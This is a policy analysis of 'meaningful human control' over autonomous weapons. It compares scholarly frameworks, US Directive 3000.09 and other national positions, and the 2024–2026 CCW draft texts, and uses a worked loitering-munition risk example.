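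Tracking requires more than a good test score. The paper describes software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. But most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, and the software was detecting the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised tanks by some feature of the background could pass its trials and then fail in the same way. Probabilistic systems can still meet the tracking condition if they are reliable enough for their purpose.

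The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that this person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own responsibility for it. Responsibility can originate well before the event. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do. If the designers made that check impossible, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

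Together these conditions permit a weapon with no operator after launch, as long as it responds to the relevant features of the situation and a suitable person understood what it would do. They rule out a weapon that needs a person's approval for every strike if its suggestions depend on irrelevant features and nobody involved realises this. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which applies the theory to cars, explains that control in this sense is a matter of degree and depends less on a causal link between person and machine than on how well the machine's behaviour matches the person's reasons.

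Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to come from designers, programmers or legislators, not only from the operator. This conflicts with Article 36's view that nobody can program the legal judgement about an attack into a machine. They could reply that their "system" includes the weapon's operators as well as its software, but their definition does not require any of those operators to make a judgement at the time of the attack.

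We blame the drunk driver for having given up control before the crash. Tracing can therefore identify someone to hold responsible for an attack that nobody controlled, and only the tracking condition can secure control over the attack itself. Kozlovski raises the further problem that the relevant reasons may not favour any single course of action. Proportionality seems an obvious example, since two conscientious officers with the same facts may disagree about whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. If the reasons do not settle the question, a weapon has no single answer to track.

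### Different control for different weapons

Can one standard serve for every weapon? Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), think not. They begin with what human control is for. It should act as a fail-safe when a weapon malfunctions, ensure that someone can be held accountable, and keep decisions about people's lives with a moral agent. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

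| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can override it |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human part |

The default would be L1 or L2, and states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. L3 could be enough for targets that people chose during planning, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. L3 would also be the minimum for weapons aimed at people in places without civilians, such as a South Korean sentry robot in the demilitarised zone, so that someone can see whether a person is surrendering or wounded. L4 might be acceptable for purely defensive systems such as Iron Dome.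 Weapons that loiter, swarm or use machine learning to make decisions are less predictable, so they would need control closer to L1 or L2.

At the first three levels, a person chooses or approves every target, so the weapon is not autonomous in the usual sense. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest exceptions, but only the one for defensive systems would allow an autonomous weapon. Their proposal amounts to a ban with an exemption for air defence, unless states agree on further exemptions. The advantage is that a government that wants less control has to persuade the others first.

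Amoroso and Tamburrini also set conditions on the quality of the human role, saying that operators should receive information they can interpret and an explanation of why the machine proposes a target. They acknowledge that this was difficult to achieve with deep neural networks when they wrote.

### One munition, two missions

A hypothetical example shows where these accounts differ. An army believes there are enemy armoured vehicles in a district and sends a loitering munition that will strike the first object matching their profile. In fact, the only vehicles there are civilian. There are 5 per square kilometre, and new traffic replaces them once an hour. Each vehicle the munition meets has an independent 0.5% chance of producing a false match.

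The munition meets the vehicles that are present at the start and those that arrive during its search. Over an area of *A* square kilometres and a search of *T* hours, their number is

*N* = 5 × *A* × (1 + *T*)

and the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.995^*N*.

On a 15-minute mission over 4 square kilometres, the munition encounters 25 vehicles, including 5 that arrive after the start. The chance of at least one false match is about 12%. On a 6-hour mission over 100 square kilometres, it encounters 3,500 vehicles, and the chance of avoiding a false match is about one in 40 million.

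The sensor and software are the same on both missions. Engineers would have to make false matches 140 times rarer to bring the longer mission's risk down to 12%. The limits on area and time both matter, though in this example area matters more. Searching the small area for 6 hours would carry a risk of about 50%, while searching the large area for 15 minutes would carry a risk of about 96%.

The calculation is simplified. In practice errors tend to cluster, for example because one model of lorry resembles the target, which would lower the chance of at least one false match. The 12% also applies only if the army's intelligence is wrong, because if there were tanks in the area, the munition might find one first.

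None of the accounts discusses these missions, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from what each requires.

| Account | 4 sq km for 15 minutes | 100 sq km for 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC | Only with live awareness of the area, time to deliberate and a means to abort | No, since nobody could have full awareness of so large an area |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, if the commander knows the risk and can judge the attack lawful | No, since an informed commander could not expect a lawful result |
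| Article 36 | Probably, if the information is recent | No |
| SIPRI and ICRC | Depends on the limits states set; no under the ICRC's own, because civilians are present | No under any serious limit on area, time or surroundings |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Possibly, if the "system" includes the commander who set the limits | Fails tracking, but may pass tracing |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Only if a person selects each target | Only if a person selects each target |

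Under Horowitz and Scharre's account, whether a mission is under meaningful human control depends on what the commander knows. If nobody has counted the traffic or measured how often the sensor is fooled, the commander cannot estimate the risk, and even the short mission does not qualify. They do not require a way to abort either mission.

The tracking condition is harder to apply. If we judge the munition one vehicle at a time, it performs equally well on both missions, since it correctly ignores 99.5% of civilian vehicles. The missions differ only if we judge each as a whole, including the commander's choice of area and time. Even on the short mission, the munition would not take account of a bus that stopped beside a real tank. The tracing condition does not distinguish the missions any better. If a commander understood the risk and launched the six-hour search anyway, the outcome could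 clearly be traced to that commander.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule treats both missions alike, although one is far more dangerous than the other. One justification is that a force that considers a 12% risk acceptable may accept it repeatedly. A lawyer who assessed each short mission separately would see a 12% risk every time, but if the force launched twenty of them on mistaken intelligence, the chance of at least one false match would be about 92%.

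### Can all the control come before launch?

Some think that human control can be meaningful when people exercise it while planning an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an argument that NATO's existing targeting procedures preserve meaningful human control if planners follow them correctly. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute a similar view, the "wider loop", to the Dutch government. But Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro insist that a person must make a decision close in time to each attack.

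Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that control through planning has some use when commanders already know what and where the targets are. It works much less well when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity, because the conditions that justified the launch may no longer hold when it finds one. The state still has a duty of care towards civilians but has given up its means of affecting what happens. For example, a limit on the weapon's operating time and area does not protect a column of ambulances that enters the area five minutes after launch.

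A requirement to intervene also has drawbacks. Crootof points out that automated defences work because they can engage a threat before a person knows of it, so requiring a person to think actively about each engagement could expose troops to unnecessary danger. She sees the same problem in cyber operations, which may be too fast for anyone to approve each step.

The power to intervene does not make up for loose limits either, and it helps most when the limits are already tight. Suppose that an operator must now approve every match and correctly rejects nine out of ten false ones. That rate is an assumption, and operators' real performance would have to be tested by experiment. On the short mission, the chance of striking a civilian vehicle falls from 12% to about 1%. On the six-hour mission it is still about 83%, because an operator who rejected every false match would see 17 or 18 of them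 on average.

Article 36 argues that the need for intervention grows with the time a weapon operates. This fits these results better than a rule that always or never requires intervention, but Article 36 gives no figure for how long is too long. A means to abort would also do little for the short mission if the munition dived at a vehicle within seconds of detecting it. The operator of such a weapon would need to give approval in advance, which is a different and much stricter requirement.

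### Who or what has the control?

ICRAC treats control mainly as something a commander or operator has, so it depends on what that person knows and can do during the attack. Horowitz and Scharre spread control over several people and include the weapon's design, but they leave open the level at which someone must exercise it. A senior commander controls the use of force by setting the rules of engagement, and an officer does so by ordering a particular attack. Soldiers who enter a building also control it, but they may have only a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant.

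Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven go furthest towards treating control as a property of the whole system. In the version Kozlovski describes, that system includes the social setting in which people use the technology. For a self-driving car, it includes the driver, the traffic environment, and the surrounding legal and political infrastructure.

The broad view is more realistic, since in an army no one person designs a weapon, gathers the intelligence and carries out the attack. But it also makes control easier to claim, because a ministry can point to its test reports and legal reviews even when the officer who launches the weapon knows almost nothing about the target area. Article 36 accepts that information may come from many people and machines, but it sensibly requires that someone understand the aim, the technology and the context well enough to make an informed judgement. Horowitz and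 Scharre likewise want a clearly identifiable person who decides to use lethal force.

Even an identifiable person may not be criminally liable. The campaigners argue that a duty of meaningful human control would close the accountability gap, but Crootof disagrees. She imagines a properly trained operator who makes an informed decision to use a well-tested and largely predictable weapon. The weapon then does something unexpected that amounts to a serious violation of the law of war. International criminal law requires wilful action, and nobody in this example acted wilfully.

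Her objection limits the campaigners' claim but does not refute it. A court could still punish a commander who launched a weapon without the required control, such as the one who ordered the six-hour search, but not one who met every requirement and was unlucky. For these cases Crootof proposes a separate regime of "war torts", which would deter serious violations, better identify when a state is at fault, and compensate victims.

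### Is the idea too vague to be law?

Several governments found the concept too vague, subjective and unclear, according to the report of the CCW's 2015 expert meeting, which Crootof quotes. The report also contains a warning that using meaningful human control as a legal criterion could make existing targeting law more ambiguous. Horowitz and Scharre, who tried to define the phrase, feared that without a clear definition it would become an empty platitude that only appeared to resolve the problem.

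The definitions are still partly vague. Crootof observes that if states adopted Horowitz and Scharre's components, they would argue not about "meaningful" but about what counts as an informed decision, sufficient information or proper training.

But the law of war already relies on open standards, as UNIDIR had pointed out. The law gives no ratio for "excessive" civilian harm and no list of "feasible" precautions. Crootof compares meaningful human control to the rules on weapons themselves, which prohibit those that are indiscriminate by nature or cause superfluous injury. Such rules settle the extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement about the rest. For example, when campaigners argued that antipersonnel landmines were already illegal because they were inherently indiscriminate, the United States replied that this was not true of "smart" mines that destroy or deactivate themselves.

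Like Roff and Moyes, Crootof thinks this openness can help states agree. States all recognise a right to life, for example, although they disagree about abortion and capital punishment. Flexible wording can also apply to weapons that its drafters did not foresee, and its meaning can become more concrete as states use it in their weapon reviews.

The comparison is good but not exact. "Excessive" leaves open how much civilian harm is too much, but it clearly requires comparing that harm with the military advantage. With meaningful human control, what must be controlled is also in dispute. Crootof notes that even if states settled on attacks, a person might have to control the reason for an attack, the kind of force, the victims, the time or the place. Two governments could sign the same sentence and take on different duties. A treaty would therefore need to specify at least what people must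 control, even if it left the necessary degree of control open. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, gives the need for new diplomatic language as one reason a binding rule is so difficult to achieve in the CCW, though it considers regulation feasible.

Crootof would accept the open standard only if nobody may interpret meaningful human control in a way that weakens the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. She argues that a bomber with a pilot on board may seem to offer more human control than a precision-guided munition, but the munition may be safer for the attacking force and for civilians near the target. She rejects any definition that would put control first even when this increases the risk to soldiers and civilians. People who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity are unlikely to agree.

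Her floor also raises the question of what the new standard would add. The six-hour mission is the clearest case of inadequate control in the example, but a commander who knew the figures would probably break the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks by launching it. Article 36 still sees a need for the standard because it fears that states will stretch the term "attack", in this case until it covers six hours and 100 square kilometres. A national weapon review would offer little protection, because the reviewers would be applying rules that the weapon was helping to loosen. If this is the danger, states could address much of it by limiting the area and time that a single human decision may cover, without agreeing on what "meaningful" means.

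## What do militaries say instead?

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, already requires the area and duration of an engagement to be consistent with what the commander and operator intend, but it sets no maximum for either. Its standard for the human role, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is just as open-ended. Other governments use their own phrases, several of which also allow a person to make all the judgments before launch.

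### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense has hardly changed its standard for human judgment since 2012. Its directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) stated that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "shall" be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The 2023 revision replaced "shall" with "will" and kept the rest. CNAS (2023) remarked that changing the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would have been very significant, because it had been a central part of the American position at the United Nations.

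The sentence requires designers to make judgement possible. A separate paragraph of the Department of Defense directive requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement. Neither paragraph specifies how much judgement is appropriate. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 text again left the term unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The US government defended leaving the level open in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

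The directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and engage targets on their own, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Officials check whether the design allows appropriate judgement in planning and using the weapon. A commander who has chosen the target profile, area and duration could therefore have exercised all the necessary judgement before the weapon is launched. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 CNAS paper on meaningful human control, headed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the revision came out. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

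The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to determine when to fire as long as the operator keeps control over selecting targets, but it has no equivalent condition for autonomous weapons.

Some of the directive's other requirements resemble what Article 36 asks for. The technology must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain it. The interface must show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and the services must certify that operators have had suitable training. The directive requires clear feedback on the state of the system, but it is less specific about what the operator must know about the place where the weapon will strike. It leaves that largely to the law of war and the rules of engagement.

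It also doesn't demand the lowest possible risk. The department wants to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", a term that includes unacceptable harm to civilians as well as strikes on the wrong target. The glossary defines minimising as reducing the risk to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. This is a reasonable position for an armed force, since any weapon it fires could hit the wrong target. But it leaves the department to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

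### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. A working group of lawyers, testers and military staff supports them.

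At the first review, the officials examine a design and plans. They verify that the weapon can keep to the intended time and area, that its way of selecting targets accounts for risks to other people and objects, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second review, they need results, including those of tests under realistic conditions with possible enemy countermeasures. They also verify that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in an unintended way.

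The loitering munition from the earlier example, which searches for air-defence radars, would need both reviews. If its makers later added a profile for military lorries, it would probably need both again, because the directive requires a new review when the targets differ substantially from those already approved. The same applies to substantial changes in the algorithms, missions, surroundings or expected countermeasures.

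Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms by firing at objects, when an attack is too fast or too large for slower defences.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles by firing at objects.
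- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

These weapons still go through the ordinary acquisition process, testing and legal review. The exemptions for defence are easy to justify where the weapon fires at missiles and a crew can switch it off. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends more on intention. As Just Security notes, some weapons are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy, and they can avoid the senior review if officials don't regard their autonomous capability as an intended mode. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside its exemption without specific approval, but this safeguard relies on them to follow the rule in wartime, when they have the most reason to want the extra capability.

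In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define that phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts.

Outsiders can see little of how the policy works in practice. Nine months after the revision took effect, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department was staying quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. The policy also binds only that department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

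The review also depends on other offices. Officials must verify that a weapon with AI is consistent with the department's Responsible AI strategy, but that strategy is unfinished. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts were incomplete as of April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division responsible had filled three of its ten authorised posts. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

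The GAO also surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different AI weapon or tool. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The uncertainty about monitoring matters because the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon enters service. But the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and others were tools for surveillance or decision-making that may never need the senior review. The answers raise doubts about the department's capacity to check its weapons, but do not establish that it fielded any in breach of the directive.

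### Has the policy changed since 2023?

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, still treated the directive as the department's policy in March 2026. By then, political pressure favoured faster adoption. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It also led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

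The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. It is unconfirmed whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest version whose wording is publicly established.

The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It never uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A system with a person on the loop could meet this definition. The memorandum also seeks to prevent suppliers from disabling or altering a system the armed forces depend on, which is a different kind of control. Its section on accountability covers free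 speech, privacy and the civil liberties of Americans, but does not address people near a target.

In a letter to Hegseth that month, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of a hurried revision. He was concerned about changes that would shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement over the use of force.

The military's targeting doctrine has changed more visibly. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article published by NDTV, describes a revision that officials approved in April 2026 but did not release. The doctrine states that a person currently initiates actions, and describes future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The same chapter warns of serious moral and legal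 dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

A Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That is stricter than what Directive 3000.09 requires. The statement may describe current practice accurately, but the directive lets the department change that practice, and the new doctrine says it may have to. To make the official's statement a lasting restriction, a government would have to write it into the policy.

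### The words other governments use

In 2013 a British minister promised that weapons would always be under human control. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, refers instead to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits in advance. This policy is clearer than the old pledge because it makes explicit that control may end at launch, but it is also weaker because a person can be involved in an attack without deciding much about it.

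Two of the six principles of responsible use in NATO's 2021 artificial intelligence strategy concern the human role. Allies should develop and use AI with appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility, and should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The wording closely follows the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Because the principles cover every military use of AI, from maintenance to missiles, they do not specify what a commander must do before or during an attack.

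Russia has argued in the UN talks that existing law is sufficient. It accepts that people should retain control over weapons, but wants each state to choose how. Israel uses the term "appropriate human judgement", and includes judgement exercised from the design stage onwards.

China's position is less restrictive than it sounds. In a 2018 paper for the talks, China characterised the weapons at issue by five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. A munition with an off switch lacks one of these features. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five, so a ban on this category would restrict armed forces very little. China has since distinguished such unacceptable weapons from acceptable ones that remain under human control.

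Some governments, such as Denmark's, accept the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". The Dutch government also adopted it in the mid-2010s, but its "wider loop" counts decisions people make while planning an attack as human control. On that reading, a commander could launch a munition that nobody can recall and still have meaningful control over it. The Dutch position is therefore closer to the American one than the difference in wording suggests.

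| Source | Wording | What it requires | When a person must act | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2023) | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Design, testing and training that allow it | No fixed moment; planning may suffice | Within the Defense Department; officials can waive the senior review |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Context-appropriate human involvement | Supervision or preset operating limits | Before or during the attack | As national policy |
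| NATO (2021) | Appropriate levels of judgment and care | Human responsibility and a means to deactivate | Not specified | As a political commitment |
| Russia | Human control in a form each state chooses | Compliance with existing law | Each state decides | Only through existing law |
| China (2018) | Human control, contrasted with five prohibited features | Some human part and a way to stop the weapon | At some point in its operation | As a negotiating position |
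| Israel | Appropriate human judgement | Judgement in design, testing and deployment | May be before the attack | As a negotiating position |
| Netherlands (mid-2010s) | Meaningful human control | Human decisions on target and deployment | Before launch may suffice | As national policy |

None of these texts limits how long or how far a weapon may search after a person's last decision, so the case against the six-hour search in the earlier example would still depend on the existing law of war.

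### Why "judgment" rather than "control"?

In its 2018 paper, the US government began its argument, much as Article 36 does, with someone pressing a button. This operator could control every aspect of a weapon but only pressed a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommended, and so would exercise hardly any judgement. But a commander who understands a munition and chooses when and where to launch it exercises a good deal of judgement without controlling its flight. The government concluded that weapons should be assessed by how well they carry out their users' intentions.

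This is a good objection to anyone who equates control with a hand on the trigger. It works less well against Article 36 or Docherty, who also reject that reading. They want the person to have understanding and the means to act on it.

The second argument is that automation can spare civilians. A companion American paper from 2018 suggested that munitions could deactivate themselves if they miss their target, software could alert commanders to civilians nearby, and automated target recognition could help a weapon hit the intended object. NSPM-11 says more generally that AI, adopted appropriately, can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. Russia has similarly argued that machines could make fewer errors than human operators. If this is right, requiring human control could lead to more deaths.

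Most of the American examples do not need an autonomous weapon. A bomb can guide itself precisely to a building that a person chose. Software can warn of a school near the target and leave the decision to the commander. The only claim that supports letting a machine select targets is that it selects them better than a person does. NSPM-11 offers no figures for that claim, and precise guidance is not evidence for it, because a precise weapon can still hit the wrong vehicle.

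In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a ground combat case that bears on both sides of the argument. In August 2009 his Ranger platoon had been fighting for twenty hours in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

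Ramos still wants people to make the decision. A child crouching at a roadside may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers interpret behaviour and context to tell these apart, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less for them to misidentify. His own mistake shows that human approval doesn't guarantee a correct decision, but it is a better argument for giving soldiers better information than for removing them.

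The ICRC responds to the accuracy argument by saying that the law applies to each attack, not to average performance. A weapon might make fewer mistakes than soldiers over a year and still strike something its user could not foresee, so the user would be unable to judge whether that strike was proportionate.

Accuracy does not settle the matter for campaigners who object on grounds of dignity. The disagreement over legal duties is easier to narrow, because a force could publish test results for a specific weapon in specific surroundings and compare them with the performance of trained crews. Tests in a desert would reveal little about how the two compare in a city, and the comparison would not establish who should be responsible for what the weapon does.

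### How armed forces describe their own programmes

The British Army tried out ASGARD, a network for finding and striking targets, in Estonia in May 2025. It links drones and other sensors to software and weapons, including one-way attack drones, to shorten the time between detecting a target and hitting it. The Ministry of Defence presents the software as decision support, with people deciding whether to strike.

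On that description, ASGARD as a whole is not an autonomous weapon, and it fits the middle column of the earlier step-by-step table of an attack. Software helps to identify targets and match them with weapons, and a person approves the engagement. The label is accurate, but it doesn't indicate how many proposals an officer receives, how long they have for each, or how often they reject one. A faster network can give the officer more time to think or more targets to approve, depending on how commanders use it. The 2022 policy does not set a minimum time for either case.

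The Pentagon describes its targeting software in similar terms. In June 2026 its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced a network of AI agents that would give commanders better information faster while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reported. Under the doctrine approved two months earlier, AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, and to speed up operations. Both can be true, and the officer loses nothing if the software saves time only on collecting and sorting information. But if staff also spend less time checking whether the information is right, a person may remain at the centre of the decision with less to base it on.

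Another American programme, the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, consists of uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. One, the YFQ-44A Fury, went into production in March 2026. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) describes its software as "human-on-the-loop". The software combines sensor data, classifies threats, ranks priorities, divides an operator's general instructions into tasks, and coordinates several aircraft under one person. According to the article, the software proposes actions but does not independently authorise or use lethal force.

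A person who must authorise every use of lethal force is "in the loop" rather than "on the loop". The difference matters because Directive 3000.09 generally requires a senior review for an aircraft that can attack by itself but exempts a semi-autonomous one. The functions described in the article suggest a semi-autonomous aircraft, but the article's label suggests one that can attack by itself. Anyone assessing the programme would need to know which type the Air Force intends, and whether the aircraft also has a mode for the other.

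Even if a person authorises each strike, software has already processed much of the information they judge. The aircraft's software selects which objects to report as threats and which to prioritise. In a test in February 2026, a Fury switched between two companies' software in mid-flight and completed the same mission points with each. The test did not show that the two programs would classify the same lorry in the same way. The Lieber Institute article itself warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, and says that proprietary algorithms are difficult to validate fully.

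Future American programmes may strain the review process more than the wording. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would combine the buying and use of drones (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to adapt their equipment in rapid cycles, with decisions and money closer to the front. An internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. Its approved mission is to build cost-effective uncrewed systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The mission statement does not mention human judgement, but this means little in itself, since a short statement need not repeat every policy that applies.

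The emphasis on rapid change matters more. Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon needs two new senior reviews whenever its algorithms or targets change substantially from what officials approved. A unit that alters its drones every few weeks could overwhelm three of the most senior people in the Pentagon with reviews, unless officials treated most changes as minor, used the waiver or rewrote the rule.

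The department has already shortened some checks. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, directs lawyers to complete legal reviews generally within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for any refusal. Ten days may be enough for a jammer that resembles one the lawyers have reviewed. But many counter-drone weapons defend bases by firing at objects while an operator supervises. That would exempt them from the senior review, leaving the legal review as one of the few independent checks.

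## What has happened to the idea in the UN talks?

National policies let each defence ministry decide how far and how long a weapon may search after a person's last decision. An international rule could set a common limit, and the CCW's members spent 2024 to 2026 drafting a text that might become such a rule. The text has a clause on the human role, but it omits the campaigners' word "meaningful". Before adopting the text in September 2026, states also cut several requirements that made the clause specific.

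### From a principle to a draft rule

In 2019 the CCW's members agreed on guiding principles for these weapons. According to a German news report, Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the principles say that international law takes precedence and that people must bear responsibility for the use of the weapons at all times. Requiring human responsibility is weaker than requiring human control. The review conference of December 2021 could agree only to acknowledge these principles again and send the subject back to the experts.

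In 2023 the members gave the GGE, their group of experts, a more ambitious task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch government's statement *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this wording carefully crafted. The wording let governments that oppose a treaty help draft text that could one day go into one.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it during the talks. He told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group had met formally for thirty days over three years, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so quotations from them may be wrong by a word or two.

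The November 2024 version included a prohibition on weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. This was close to the first tier of the campaigners' proposed two-tier treaty. But the meaning of "context-appropriate" was unsettled in 2025, when the chair asked delegations whether the term reflected the possibility of indirect human control, for instance before the weapon selects a target (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

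### The clause of December 2025

By 18 December 2025 the prohibition had become a statement of need. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law, in particular IHL. States "should" ensure it through measures that include:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and has due regard for ethical considerations;
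- limits on the scale of the operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a safeguard against the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or neutralises itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

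The change from a prohibition to a need matters because under a prohibition, the absence of control is itself a violation. If control is needed only to ensure compliance with the law, a government whose attack turned out to be lawful can argue that it had enough control.

Even so, the clause was much more specific than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". It named most of the things that Article 36, SIPRI and the ICRC had proposed to limit, but it set no figures and would not by itself have ruled out the six-hour search over 100 square kilometres in the earlier example. Another sentence in the same part of the text might have, because it prohibited using a weapon whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. According to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026), the chair had only recently moved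 the human-control clause into that part.

Campaigners thought the text described part of what they wanted. In a statement to the group in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots argued that accountability requires meaningful human control, so it welcomed the paragraph that asked states to provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training.

### The draft report of July 2026

The chair, In den Bosch, circulated a draft of the group's final report on 7 July. Paragraph 36 contained the human-control clause, and "context-appropriate" seems to have been dropped from the main sentence. As China later read it aloud, that sentence said human judgement and control with regard to the weapons "are needed" to uphold compliance with international law. The draft added that this did not necessarily mean constant direct human control. Control that is not constant or direct can include limits that people set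 beforehand, so the chair had in effect replaced a vague adjective with an answer to his own question of 2025.

The subparagraphs kept most of the December measures. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty delivered on 1 September, lists a responsible chain of command, restrictions on the operation (still including the number of engagements), assurances that only a person can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

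The July draft was stronger than the December text in one respect. One of its later paragraphs required the weapons' operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the December text had named none of these qualities. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the requirements on testing, predictability and reliability "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful".

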